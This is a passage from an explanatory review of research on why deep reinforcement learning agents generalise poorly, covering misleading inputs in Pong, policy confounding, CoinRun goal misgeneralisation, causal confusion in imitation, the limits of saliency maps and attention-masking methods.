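The reason is that the game's opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation between them was 0.996, where 1 would be perfect. The ball also flickers on screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable input during training.

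To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. The ball was still visible, yet the SCoBots played no better than random. So did ordinary PPO agents trained on pixels, and DQN agents suffered similar losses. Hiding the opponent also makes the picture unfamiliar, which could explain part of the drop. The "lazy" opponent avoids that problem because its paddle stays visible but no longer moves reliably with the ball. PPO's score fell sharply against it in the HackAtari tests. The decision tree and the two altered games all suggest that the agents rely on the opponent's paddle.

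The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots. These scored 17.5 on the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots that could see the opponent, a difference well within the variation between runs. They could also play when the opponent was invisible. The original agents had therefore not needed the input that misled them, because the ball was enough to play well. In another experiment, the researchers kept the opponent in the list but added a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height. Those agents didn't learn to rely on the opponent either.

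Importance maps, a common diagnostic tool, had not revealed the problem. They mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, and in *Pong* they highlighted the player, the ball and the opponent, as one would expect for a competent agent. Such a map can show that an input affects the policy, but not what the policy uses it for.

### Correlations that the agent creates

In *Pong*, the game's programmers created the correlation. An agent can also create one through its own behaviour, which *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls policy confounding. The paper's main example is a small maze with two goals at the far end. At the start the agent sees a green or purple signal, which indicates the goal that gives a reward of +1. The other goal gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. After the first step the agent sees only its location, though it can remember earlier observations.

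An agent that wanders has to remember the signal. Once it has found the shortest routes, it always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, so its location reveals which signal it saw. It can then forget the signal and still reach the right goal every time, as long as nothing pushes it off its path.

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, then tested them in a version of the maze with a patch of ice that made them slip from one path to the other. The agents could have reached the same positions in the original maze, and the signal still identified the right goal. But after slipping, the agents could no longer choose the right goal.

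The formal definition compares what an agent observes with what would happen if someone intervened. Let $\Phi(s_t)$ be the part of the situation that the agent's internal representation keeps. The policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some situation and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s_t), a_t) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)), a_t)$$

or if the same mismatch appears in predictions of the next state. The symbol $\mathrm{do}$ means setting those variables by force and considering every situation compatible with them, including situations that the policy never visits. In the maze, an agent that follows its usual routes and arrives at the green goal always earns +1. If someone placed it at the green goal without regard to the signal, it would earn +1 or −1. With both signals equally likely, the average would be 0.

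Suau and colleagues prove that a representation is confounded in this sense whenever the policy's habits allow it to omit a variable that the full task requires. Habits can also add variables that the task doesn't require. If an agent takes the same route in every episode, a clock indicates where the agent is, so the policy can use the clock instead of the agent's surroundings.

To check that the maze agents had stopped using the signal, the researchers changed green to purple in the agents' memory and measured how much their choice of action changed. Before training, the choice hardly changed anywhere in the maze. After 10,000 steps, it changed strongly at the end of the upper path, where the agent has to choose a goal. By 30,000 steps this effect had weakened, and by 100,000 it had disappeared, while the signal's effect at the starting point had grown. The agents had learned to use the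 right input and then lost the ability as their routes became fixed.

PPO is especially vulnerable because it learns only from games played with its current policy. In three small grid worlds, its score on the altered versions rose at first and then fell as the agent settled on a route. DQN, whose replay memory also holds experience from earlier policies, kept performing optimally when its memory held 100,000 steps. With a memory of 10,000 steps, its score in the altered maze fell too. DQN could do well even with the smaller memory if it kept taking random actions 10% of the time.

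Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones protected it in the maze, but not in a task where the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. In training the agent always started at the key's end, so being near the door came to mean that it had the key. At test time it started near the door without the key. The random actions probably put it in that situation too rarely during training.

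The problem doesn't depend on memory. In another of the grid worlds, the agent always sees its row and column, but the best route stays in the top row, so an agent trained with PPO learns to ignore the row. When an obstacle forces the agent into the bottom row, it fails.

These are teaching examples, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often the same thing happens in realistic tasks. This explanation would fit what Witty and colleagues saw in *Amidar*, where earlier versions of the agent generalised slightly better than the final one and random actions at the start of each game helped most. But those agents were DQNs, and nobody checked whether they had stopped using an input they had once relied on.

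### The same situation in a different picture

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes misleading input within the image the agent sees. Its example is *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a game in which the agent earns reward by moving right. Maps of the network's sensitivity highlighted the timer in the corner and the clouds behind the character, both of which change as the agent advances.

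Such maps are weak evidence, as the *Pong* case shows, but Song and colleagues also ran a more direct test. When they hid everything except the scoreboard and timer, an agent could still learn to reach the training target of 5,000 points. They then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. On 11 unseen levels, the average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with the original DQN network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with the IMPALA network. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gain was probably real. But it was modest, so most of the difficulty with new levels must have come from something else.

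To study the problem in isolation, they kept the underlying task fixed and changed only how it appeared. In level $\theta$, the agent observes

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the state, $f$ produces features that look the same in every level, $g_\theta$ produces features specific to that level, and $h$ joins the two. In a game, $f$ might draw the character and the monsters, and $g_\theta$ the scenery. The level-specific part isn't random noise. It can contain complete information about the state, but in a code that changes from level to level.

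A linear control problem shows why this is a trap. Suppose the best action is $Ps$, for some matrix $P$. The agent sees $W_c s$, which is the shared part, and $W_\theta s$, which is the level-specific part. Both matrices preserve the state exactly, so multiplying by the transpose recovers it ($W^\top W s = s$). In a single training level, the agent can divide its reliance between the two parts in any proportion $\alpha$:

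$$a = \alpha P W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s) = Ps$$

Every value of $\alpha$ gives the perfect action. In a new level $\theta'$, however, the agent applies the old decoder to the new code, and the action becomes

$$a = \alpha P s + (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'} s$$

The last term is scrambled, so only $\alpha = 1$ is safe.

Gradient descent does not favour that value. In a simple least-squares version that starts with all weights at zero, the two parts fit the training level equally well, so they receive equal weight and $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$. With $n$ training levels whose codes barely overlap, the share of the common part rises to about $n/(n+1)$, the same formula as in the four-input example with irrelevant inputs. For a one-step version of the control problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent from random initial weights can't remove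 the level-specific part, so some generalisation gap must remain.

In the full control problem, the agent received 100 shared inputs and, by default, 1,000 level-specific ones. The gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs, so quadrupling them would about double it. Adding layers to the policy, or widening it, reduced the gap, which is surprising because a stack of linear layers can't represent anything a single linear layer can't. The extra layers changed which of the equally good solutions gradient descent reached, and the policies it found had smaller weights overall.

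Larger networks often helped in nonlinear tasks too, including balancing a pole and making a simulated body swim, although the benefit depended on the task and the network's design. A possible reason comes from an experiment in which three convolutional networks received only the level-specific part of the observation, so they could learn only a separate code for each level. On the linear control problem, the original DQN network, with 600,000 weights, could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA, with 622,000, could memorise two but not five. A larger version of IMPALA, with 823,000, couldn't memorise even two. This largest network, which was the least able to learn the misleading codes, generalised best of the three when the shared part was visible.

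Results on CoinRun were less clear. Bigger fully connected networks did better when trained on unlimited levels. The researchers also trained 16 architectures, most designed for image recognition, on only 100 levels. All scored 9 or 10 out of 10 in training, but their scores on unseen levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. Three versions of one design, with 50, 101 and 152 layers, scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5, so extra depth did not visibly help that design. CoinRun levels also differ in layout, so these gaps don't measure only the effect of misleading scenery.

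*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general difficulty similarly: many policies fit the training data, but few capture how the environment works. If this is right, a larger network helps only if its design happens to steer learning towards one of those few.

### The coin that moved

In the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that learns to go right earns the same reward as one that learns to go to the coin, however many levels it trains on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on the usual levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

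Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent still plays skilfully but runs past the coin, as if it had a different goal. In an ordinary failure, the agent loses its ability to play and, for example, gets stuck against the first obstacle.

To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through the environment. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward function, and the path has probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$. In the other, it is following an arbitrary rule that serves no goal, and the path has probability $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low but, on average,

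$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

In a small grid world, researchers could calculate the probability that a policy was goal-directed. It was 99.99% for a policy that reliably headed for the goal's old position and 6.7% for one that got stuck when its starting position changed. This calculation isn't practical for a game like CoinRun, so the claim about the coin rests on watching what the agents do.

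A success rate alone can be misleading here, because an agent running right will often bump into the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava more often. It didn't seek out the coin, and after passing the coin it kept moving to the right.

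The end of a level also has a wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to test whether the agent was heading for it or just moving right. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. But the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. In place of the coin, the policy had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall.

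This result complicates the finding by Hilton and colleagues that a CoinRun network trained on many levels had features for coins. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post, applied the same tools with the coin moved and found that it generally no longer raised the network's estimate of success. Hilton agreed in a comment that the agent was clearly trying to reach the end of the level, but he pointed out that the analysis of its features was flawed because the agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun and was tested on the slightly different Procgen version. The graphics had therefore changed along with the coin's position. A network may well detect coins without steering the agent toward them, but this analysis doesn't show exactly how the detection failed.

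When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents missed it far less often. A commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's post read the graph as showing a fall to about a third. Randomising the coin's position in more levels helped further, but the same commenter noted that agents then died or got stuck more often.

### When an extra input makes an imitator worse

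Imitation learning allows a clearer test of misleading inputs because researchers can add one without changing anything else. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict a demonstrator's actions from recorded observations. The network takes no actions during training and receives no reward.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained to imitate the driver can learn to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts the driver's braking very well. When the network drives the car itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network never starts braking. If the dashboard is covered during training, the network has to look for pedestrians instead.

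They tested the idea on two control tasks and three Atari games, including *Pong*. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, except that one group also received the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. In *Pong*, the extra number made predictions on held-out demonstrations more accurate but lowered the reward when the network played. Across the tasks, networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did.

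A network can predict a demonstrator's actions well and still play badly. Suppose the demonstrator repeats the previous action 90% of the time. A network that always copies the previous action predicts 90% of the demonstrator's actions correctly without using the ball's position. But when the network plays, the previous action is its own, so if it starts by standing still, it never moves.

De Haan and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues' earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Only one of the two networks saw where the car had recently been.

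| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the demonstrator better but drove worse. A car's past positions are useful, but they also reveal the driver's recent actions, which the network can copy. Wang and colleagues hadn't set out to study causal confusion, so the problem can arise without anyone adding a misleading number to the screen. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this copying as a widespread form of causal confusion and studies it in more realistic tasks than most of those de Haan and colleagues used.

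### Why trial and error helps, and when it doesn't

An agent that learns by reinforcement should be less prone to this mistake. If it copies its previous action and stands still, it loses points, and training changes the policy. De Haan and colleagues used the same principle to repair their imitators. They trained a single network that could work with any subset of its inputs:

$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\, G]\big)$$

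Here $X$ is the list of inputs and $G$ is a mask of ones and zeros. Multiplying them element by element blanks the inputs where $G$ is zero, and the network also receives $G$. After training the network with random masks, the researchers let it play with different masks and recorded the total reward for each game. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion possible masks, so they assumed that each input contributes separately to the reward and estimated its contribution by linear regression.

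In the two control tasks, this method found the correct inputs within tens of episodes. In *Pong*, it brought the reward back to the level of a network that had never seen the extra number. But the inputs had to correspond to separate features. When the researchers mixed them together in one control task, the reward got worse.

The *Pong* result also shows a limit of trial and error. The method discarded the number on the screen but kept both paddles and the ball. Trial and error could not reveal that the opponent's paddle could be misleading, because the opponent followed the ball in every game the method played.

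An agent's actions can only test the things they affect. A network that copies its previous action can learn not to, because it controls that action. But a CoinRun agent can't move the coin, and a *Pong* agent can't stop its opponent from following the ball, so no amount of experience in those environments will distinguish a policy that relies on the misleading input from one that relies on the right one.

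In policy confounding, the agent's own behavior helps create the misleading correlation. The agent in the maze could break the link between location and signal by taking the other path, but it stops taking that path because the detour reduces its reward. *Breaking Habits* (2025), which follows up the work of Suau and colleagues, contrasts this with imitation, where the learner plays no part in creating the correlation. It studies how the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same situation, affects which inputs an agent learns to represent.

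Researchers can also run the missing experiments themselves. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the system's starting state to find out which inputs they can safely hide from an imitator. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the demonstrator. They tested it on two simple tasks, balancing a pole and reaching with an arm. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses human gaze, training the imitator to attend to the parts of the image that people look at. It also improved an existing method that hides random objects during training. Gaze data add information missing from the demonstrated actions, but someone has to record where people look.

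### Is this a lack of variety under another name?

Supporters of the first explanation can object that it also accounts for all these cases. The coin misleads the agent because its position never varies, and varying it in 2% of levels largely fixes the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives even stronger evidence. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. The objection is right about the data, since an agent can keep relying on a misleading input throughout training only if it sees too few situations in which doing so reduces its reward.

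But training on more varied levels doesn't necessarily teach the agent to seek the coin. In the 2023 replication, the standard agent trained on 100,000 levels, more than enough to close the usual generalization gap in CoinRun, and it still ran past the coin. It had learned to handle obstacles, which only made it better at reaching the wrong place. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of those levels would mean changing 2,000 levels and adding none. Knowing which correlation to break can therefore save a great deal of training, since an engineer might otherwise add thousands of levels without any benefit.

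The objection applies less well to policy confounding. The maze contained all the situations the agent needed, and the agent had learned from them after 10,000 steps. The variety in the agent's routes disappeared because its policy improved. If this counts as a lack of variety, then a designer can't set variety in advance by choosing the environments.

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the *Pong* agent by deleting one input, after which it learned to follow the ball. They didn't change the game, so this repair is even harder to describe as added variety. It worked because a person had read the decision tree and knew which input to delete. Most deep RL policies can't be read that way.

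Agents also sometimes use a shortcut even when the training data contradict it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another task, agents needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, agents went out of their way to collect keys they could never use. The researchers suggest that agents prefer substitutes like these when the substitutes are simpler to learn or offer more frequent feedback than the real goal.

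Sometimes two features predict the reward equally well during training, but agents still favour one. In a final maze experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. Training hadn't favoured colour over shape, so this preference must have come from the network or the way it learned.

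## Do failing agents use too many inputs or the wrong ones?

The second and third explanations predict different things about a failing agent. If the second is right and nothing teaches agents to ignore an input, they should depend on too much of what they observe, and limiting how much they can use should make them more robust. If the third is right and agents rely on misleading inputs that work during training, an agent limited to a few inputs may still pick bad ones. For example, the *Pong* agent that follows its opponent's paddle needs little else on the screen, so it could keep following the paddle under such a limit.

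Some results fit both explanations. For example, the robot-arm agents that trained under randomised colours relied on fewer and more reliable cues than the others. To separate the explanations, researchers have to vary the number of inputs and the choice of inputs independently, and few experiments do this cleanly. Those that come closest suggest that the choice matters more, although agents seem to use somewhat more of the screen than people do.

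### How much of the screen predicts the next action

In *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) compared people with agents on six Atari games. They used recordings of four amateur players and of agents trained with a variant of DQN. The agents scored higher than people on average. For each game, they trained one network to predict the player's next action and a second to select which parts of the screen the first received. The second network divided the screen into a grid of 441 cells, and a setting controlled what share it could leave visible.

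The predictions became less accurate as more of the screen disappeared. Accuracy fell about twice as much, relative to its maximum, for the agents' actions as for the human players'. This suggests that the agents' decisions depended on more of the screen than the human players' did, which is consistent with the second explanation.

The results behind the average vary widely between games, and the confidence intervals are wide because there are only six games. Krauss and Yairi also estimated how much of the screen the predictor needed to reach 97% of its maximum accuracy. They limited these estimates to between 4% and 16%, so where the entry is 4.0, the true value may be lower.

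| Game | Agents (% of screen) | People (% of screen) |
|---|---|---|
| *Enduro* | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| *Freeway* | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 11.2 | 6.6 |
| *River Raid* | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| *Seaquest* | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| *Space Invaders* | 5.9 | 4.0 |

Agents may spread their attention more widely than people, but a small part of the screen is still enough to predict most of what they do. The average is 6.6% of the screen for agents and 5.2% for people, and in *Enduro* the percentage was higher for people.

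A part of the screen can predict an agent's action without causing it. In *Pong*, for example, either the ball or the opponent's paddle would predict the agent's next move. The method could therefore show that an agent needs little information without showing which of two matching inputs it relies on.

Krauss and Yairi tested the choice of inputs more directly in a second experiment, by training new agents that could see only part of the game's features. They compared three types of agent, with three runs for each, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent without a mask scores 1. Agents with the masks learned from human play saw 16% of the features and averaged 1.10. Agents with masks based on eye-tracking data also saw 16% but averaged 0.52. Agents with the human-play masks reversed saw the other 84% and averaged 0.68.

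The first two types had the same number of inputs, but one scored about twice as high as the other. The third had five times as many inputs as the first and still did worse, because it lacked the useful ones. The gain over unmasked agents was too small to rule out chance. All the agents played the original games, so the experiment shows which inputs help an agent learn but doesn't test how it copes when its observations change.

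### A *Pong* agent that hardly reacted to the ball

An earlier study suggests that a successful agent can use very little of the screen. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made importance maps, also called saliency maps. They blurred a small patch of the current frame, measured how much the policy's output changed, and repeated this across the screen. The saliency of the patch at position $(i,j)$ at time $t$ is

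$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2$$

where $\pi_u$ gives the network's raw scores for the possible actions, $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the latest frame.

Their *Pong* agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. While the agent was preparing this shot, the map highlighted little besides the agent's paddle, and barely highlighted even the ball. Once the agent hit the ball, the highlight moved to the ball.

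Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that worked because the ball and the opponent always behaved the same way. If so, the agent was fragile because it used too little information. An agent that ignores the ball will miss it when it takes an unfamiliar path. This would count against the second explanation, at least for this agent.

But the agent also had a memory, and the test blurred only the latest frame. Since the ball travels in straight lines between bounces, the agent could have worked out the ball's position from earlier frames. The map shows that seeing the ball in the latest frame added little, but the agent may still have used the ball. In a preliminary test, small changes to the agent's memory affected its actions most just before the ball reached the paddle.

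The maps suggested that weaker agents were attending to the wrong things. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors, which change appearance as the player eats the dots, and ignored the ghosts. In *Enduro*, a racing game, the agent focused on distant mountains instead of a car it needed to avoid. These habits fit the third explanation, if the maps show what the agents were using.

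To test the saliency maps, Greydanus and colleagues added a few pixels to the top of the screen that revealed which action an expert agent would choose, then trained networks to predict that action. For comparison, they trained other networks with random values in the same pixels. Both kinds played at or above the human reference level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them, but the maps showed the difference. Among 31 students who watched videos of the two *Breakout* agents, the share who correctly judged the agent without useful hints to be more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% when the videos included the maps.

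### Why saliency maps cannot settle the question

The planted cue was an easy case because it sat in a fixed place and the researchers knew what it meant. In ordinary games, people have to guess what a highlight means. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 46 claims about Atari agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had further experimental support.

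Atrey and colleagues ran the missing checks for three claims by changing the game itself. If they move the bricks in *Breakout*, the game draws a proper picture of the new arrangement. Blurring pixels, by contrast, can produce a picture the game would never show, so a network's reaction to it may reveal little about normal play.

*Breakout* agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind them, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. When the researchers moved the tunnel sideways or reflected the whole scene, the highlight didn't follow as it would have if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. The agent's sensitivity depended on where the tunnel was, so a general ability to recognise tunnels was not a good explanation.

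The second check used *Amidar*, where the maps highlighted the score display about as strongly as the player. The researchers held the displayed score fixed, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it every few steps with a random number. These changes affected the agent's reward by different amounts, and the irregular ones clearly lowered it, but the display stayed about as salient as before. Changes in reward and saliency were only weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27), so an observer with only the maps could not have told which changes had harmed the agent.

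In the third check, the researchers tested the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames didn't support this, and moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed their saliency.

So the maps can't show whether an agent uses too many inputs or the wrong ones, but they can help researchers choose what to change. In *Amidar*, the agent played worse when the displayed score changed irregularly, even though the score has no bearing on the best move. Atrey and colleagues had suggested that the agent might use the score to guide its route, because the game is so predictable that the same score tends to appear at the same point in each game. That would make the display a misleading input, much like the clock in policy confounding. The result favours the third explanation, though an agent that had never learned to ignore the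 display might also have played worse.

### Ten patches out of 529

If agents use too many inputs, a strict limit on the number should help. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) built such a limit into an agent's network. The network cuts each picture into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels. For each patch, it assigns weights to all the patches according to learned measures of how well they match, with the weights summing to one. It then adds up the weights each patch receives, keeps the ten patches with the highest totals and discards the rest. Only the positions of these ten patches, 20 numbers in all, go to the small network that chooses the action.

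The ranking step makes the agent hard to train by gradient descent, so Tang and colleagues used an evolution strategy. Their agent had 3,667 adjustable weights, while the PPO agent they compared it with had 445,955. They trained the agents on a car-racing game and then changed parts of the picture that the driver didn't need. The "world model" in the table first learns to compress and reconstruct the whole picture, then chooses actions from the compressed version.

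| Agent | Original game | New colours | Black bars at the sides | Red blob on the grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-patch agent | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |

The world model's results fit the second explanation particularly well. The model has to encode scenery that the driver can ignore in order to reconstruct the picture, so new scenery can disrupt its encoding. In a second game, in which the player dodges fireballs, the world model's score fell from 959 to between 218 and 243 when the walls, floor or on-screen text changed. The ten-patch agent scored 1,125 in the original game and between 934 and 1,120 in the changed versions.

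But the ten-patch agent was also trained differently and had far fewer weights than the others, and the network that chose its actions received only positions, not colours. Any of these differences could have contributed to its robustness. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes suited an agent with this kind of attention.

Other tests showed that an agent can use few inputs and still fail if they are the wrong ones. When the researchers added a second, fake lane beside the road, the agent crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with online videos, it stopped driving and attended to a cat in the videos. With random noise in place of the grass, its score fell to −58.

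They then trained new agents with the noise present from the start. These agents still picked only noisy patches and never the road, although they could use the positions of the noise to avoid driving into it. The average score rose with the number of patches an agent could use, from 452 with five to 577 with ten and 660 with 20. Scores varied a lot between episodes, but this trend is the opposite of what we would expect if agents failed because they used too many inputs. The limit reduced the number of patches the agents used without helping them choose useful ones.

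### Masks that keep only the objects

Another approach is to decide in advance what the agent may see. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* tests OCCAM, a method that finds the objects in an Atari frame and blacks out everything else. One version, the "object mask", keeps each object's appearance, while another, the "binary mask", replaces each object with a white rectangle, which removes its colour and shape. The researchers trained PPO agents on these masked frames, ordinary greyscale frames and a list of the objects' properties, with three runs of 40 million frames for each type of input. They then tested the agents on changed versions of the games without further training.

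| Game | Ordinary frames | Object masks | Binary masks | List of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*, original | 96.3 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| *Boxing*, players recoloured | −2.4 | 76.8 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| *Freeway*, original | 31.8 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 30.4 |
| *Freeway*, black cars | 23.1 | 22.4 | 33.4 | 30.3 |
| *Freeway*, stopped cars | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *Pong*, original | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
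| *Pong*, lazy opponent | −4.4 | 20.0 | 11.3 | −21.0 |

The two colour changes support the second explanation. Colour is unnecessary in *Boxing* and *Freeway*, and agents that couldn't see it kept almost their full score when it changed. That result is partly built into the test, since a new colour barely changes a picture made of white rectangles. Removing colour didn't help when the cars stopped, just as object-based agents failed earlier on HackAtari's gameplay changes.

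In *Pong*, the number of inputs does not explain which agents failed. Agents that used the list of objects had the least information, yet they lost every point to the lazy opponent. They probably relied on the opponent's position, like the SCoBots that Delfosse and colleagues examined. Agents with object masks could also see the opponent, along with much more detail, and scored 20 out of 21.

The researchers suggest that the masked agents learned to use the ball because convolutional layers process nearby parts of an image together, and the ball is next to the paddle when the agent hits it. That would favour the third explanation, because the form of the input changed which of two equally useful objects the agent relied on. But agents that saw ordinary frames did badly with the same kind of network, so the network alone can't explain the result. The result for binary masks is uncertain, with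 an interval from −2 to 20.

In *River Raid*, the player flies a jet along a river and has to avoid the banks, but the masks hid the banks. The masked agents still scored about as well as the others in the original game, where the river never changed, apparently because they had memorized its course. When the researchers straightened the river, the score with object masks fell from 7,939 to 2,904, while the score with ordinary frames fell only from 7,849 to 6,689. The masks had removed an important input, but the problem was not visible in the training scores.

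### A learned mask also has to generalise

An engineer may not know which parts of a picture matter, so other methods let the agent learn its own mask. In *MaDi*, a small network gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the pixel by that value before the picture reaches the policy. The extra network adds very few weights. If $M$ is the mask and $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel, the policy acts on

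$$\pi\big(M(s) \odot s\big)$$

Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, point out that the mask in this design may itself fail to generalise, because the network that produces it learns from the same limited training levels as the policy. The network also takes the whole picture as input, so an unfamiliar background could change how it treats every pixel. On a new level, it might hide an enemy and leave the scenery visible. The policy would then fail even if it had learned the right response to everything the mask should have shown it.

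Horsch and colleagues therefore built the mask into the policy. A convolutional network first turns the picture into a set of tokens, each of which describes one region and its position. In an attention layer, each token updates its contents with information from the others. Before this happens, a binary mask opens or closes the connection between each pair of tokens. For tokens $i$ and $j$, the network calculates a matching score $m_{ij}$ and then draws

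$$M_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(m_{ij} + \beta)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability, and $\beta$ controls how many connections start out open. A draw of 1 opens the connection and a draw of 0 closes it completely. In the first layer, each decision depends only on the two tokens involved, so a new object elsewhere can't directly affect it. Later layers use tokens updated by earlier layers, but closed connections limit how much irrelevant information those tokens contain.

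An input's information may still reach the output through another token after one connection is closed, so the method counts every open path through the network. A simplified network might have one attention layer and three tokens, for the agent, a nearby enemy and a distant wall. With every connection open, each updated token has four incoming paths, three through attention and one from its own old contents, so the output has 12 in total. If the output reads only the agent's token, and that token's attention draws only on the enemy's, two paths remain, one from the agent and one from the enemy. The wall has none, so its contents can't influence the action.

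Training adds a penalty that pushes the share of open paths towards a target $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\alpha - \frac{|A^{\text{out}}|}{\mu}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $|A^{\text{out}}|$ is the number of open paths to the output and $\mu$ is the largest possible number. The main experiments use a target of $\alpha = 0.05$.

The 5% target limits the share of paths that are open, so a policy can meet it and still use much more than 5% of the picture. In a version of the simplified network with 64 tokens, suppose the output reads every token but all the connections between tokens are closed. Only 64 of the 4,160 possible paths are then open, or 1.5%, although every token affects the action.

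### Why *Dodgeball* gains more than *Maze*

Horsch and colleagues tested the method on ten Procgen games. They trained each agent on 200 levels for 25 million steps, tested it on 100 unseen levels and repeated this with ten random seeds. For comparison, they trained an ordinary convolutional network, an attention network without a mask, and an attention network with a pixel mask like the one in *MaDi*. They expected the benefit to depend on how much of the picture a player needs. In *Dodgeball*, the agent has to avoid nearby walls, enemies and thrown balls, and can usually ignore the rest. In *Maze*, the correct turn may depend on a wall at the far end, so most of the picture matters. The table gives average returns.

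| Policy | *Dodgeball*, training levels | *Dodgeball*, unseen levels | *Maze*, training levels | *Maze*, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 6.90 | 2.19 | 9.26 | 4.69 |
| Attention, no mask | 5.33 | 3.85 | 5.78 | 4.88 |
| Attention, pixel mask | 6.81 | 4.86 | 6.34 | 4.49 |
| Sparse masked attention | 13.24 | 10.95 | 9.77 | 5.41 |

On unseen *Dodgeball* levels, the sparse policy scored almost three times as much as the same kind of attention network without a mask. In *Maze* it scored only about 11% higher. It also scored higher in the other eight games, though only slightly in some. Every sparsity target the researchers tried improved the score on unseen *Dodgeball* levels, while the benefit in *Maze* was much smaller. The second explanation predicts this pattern, since an agent gains more from ignoring inputs when there are more it can safely ignore.

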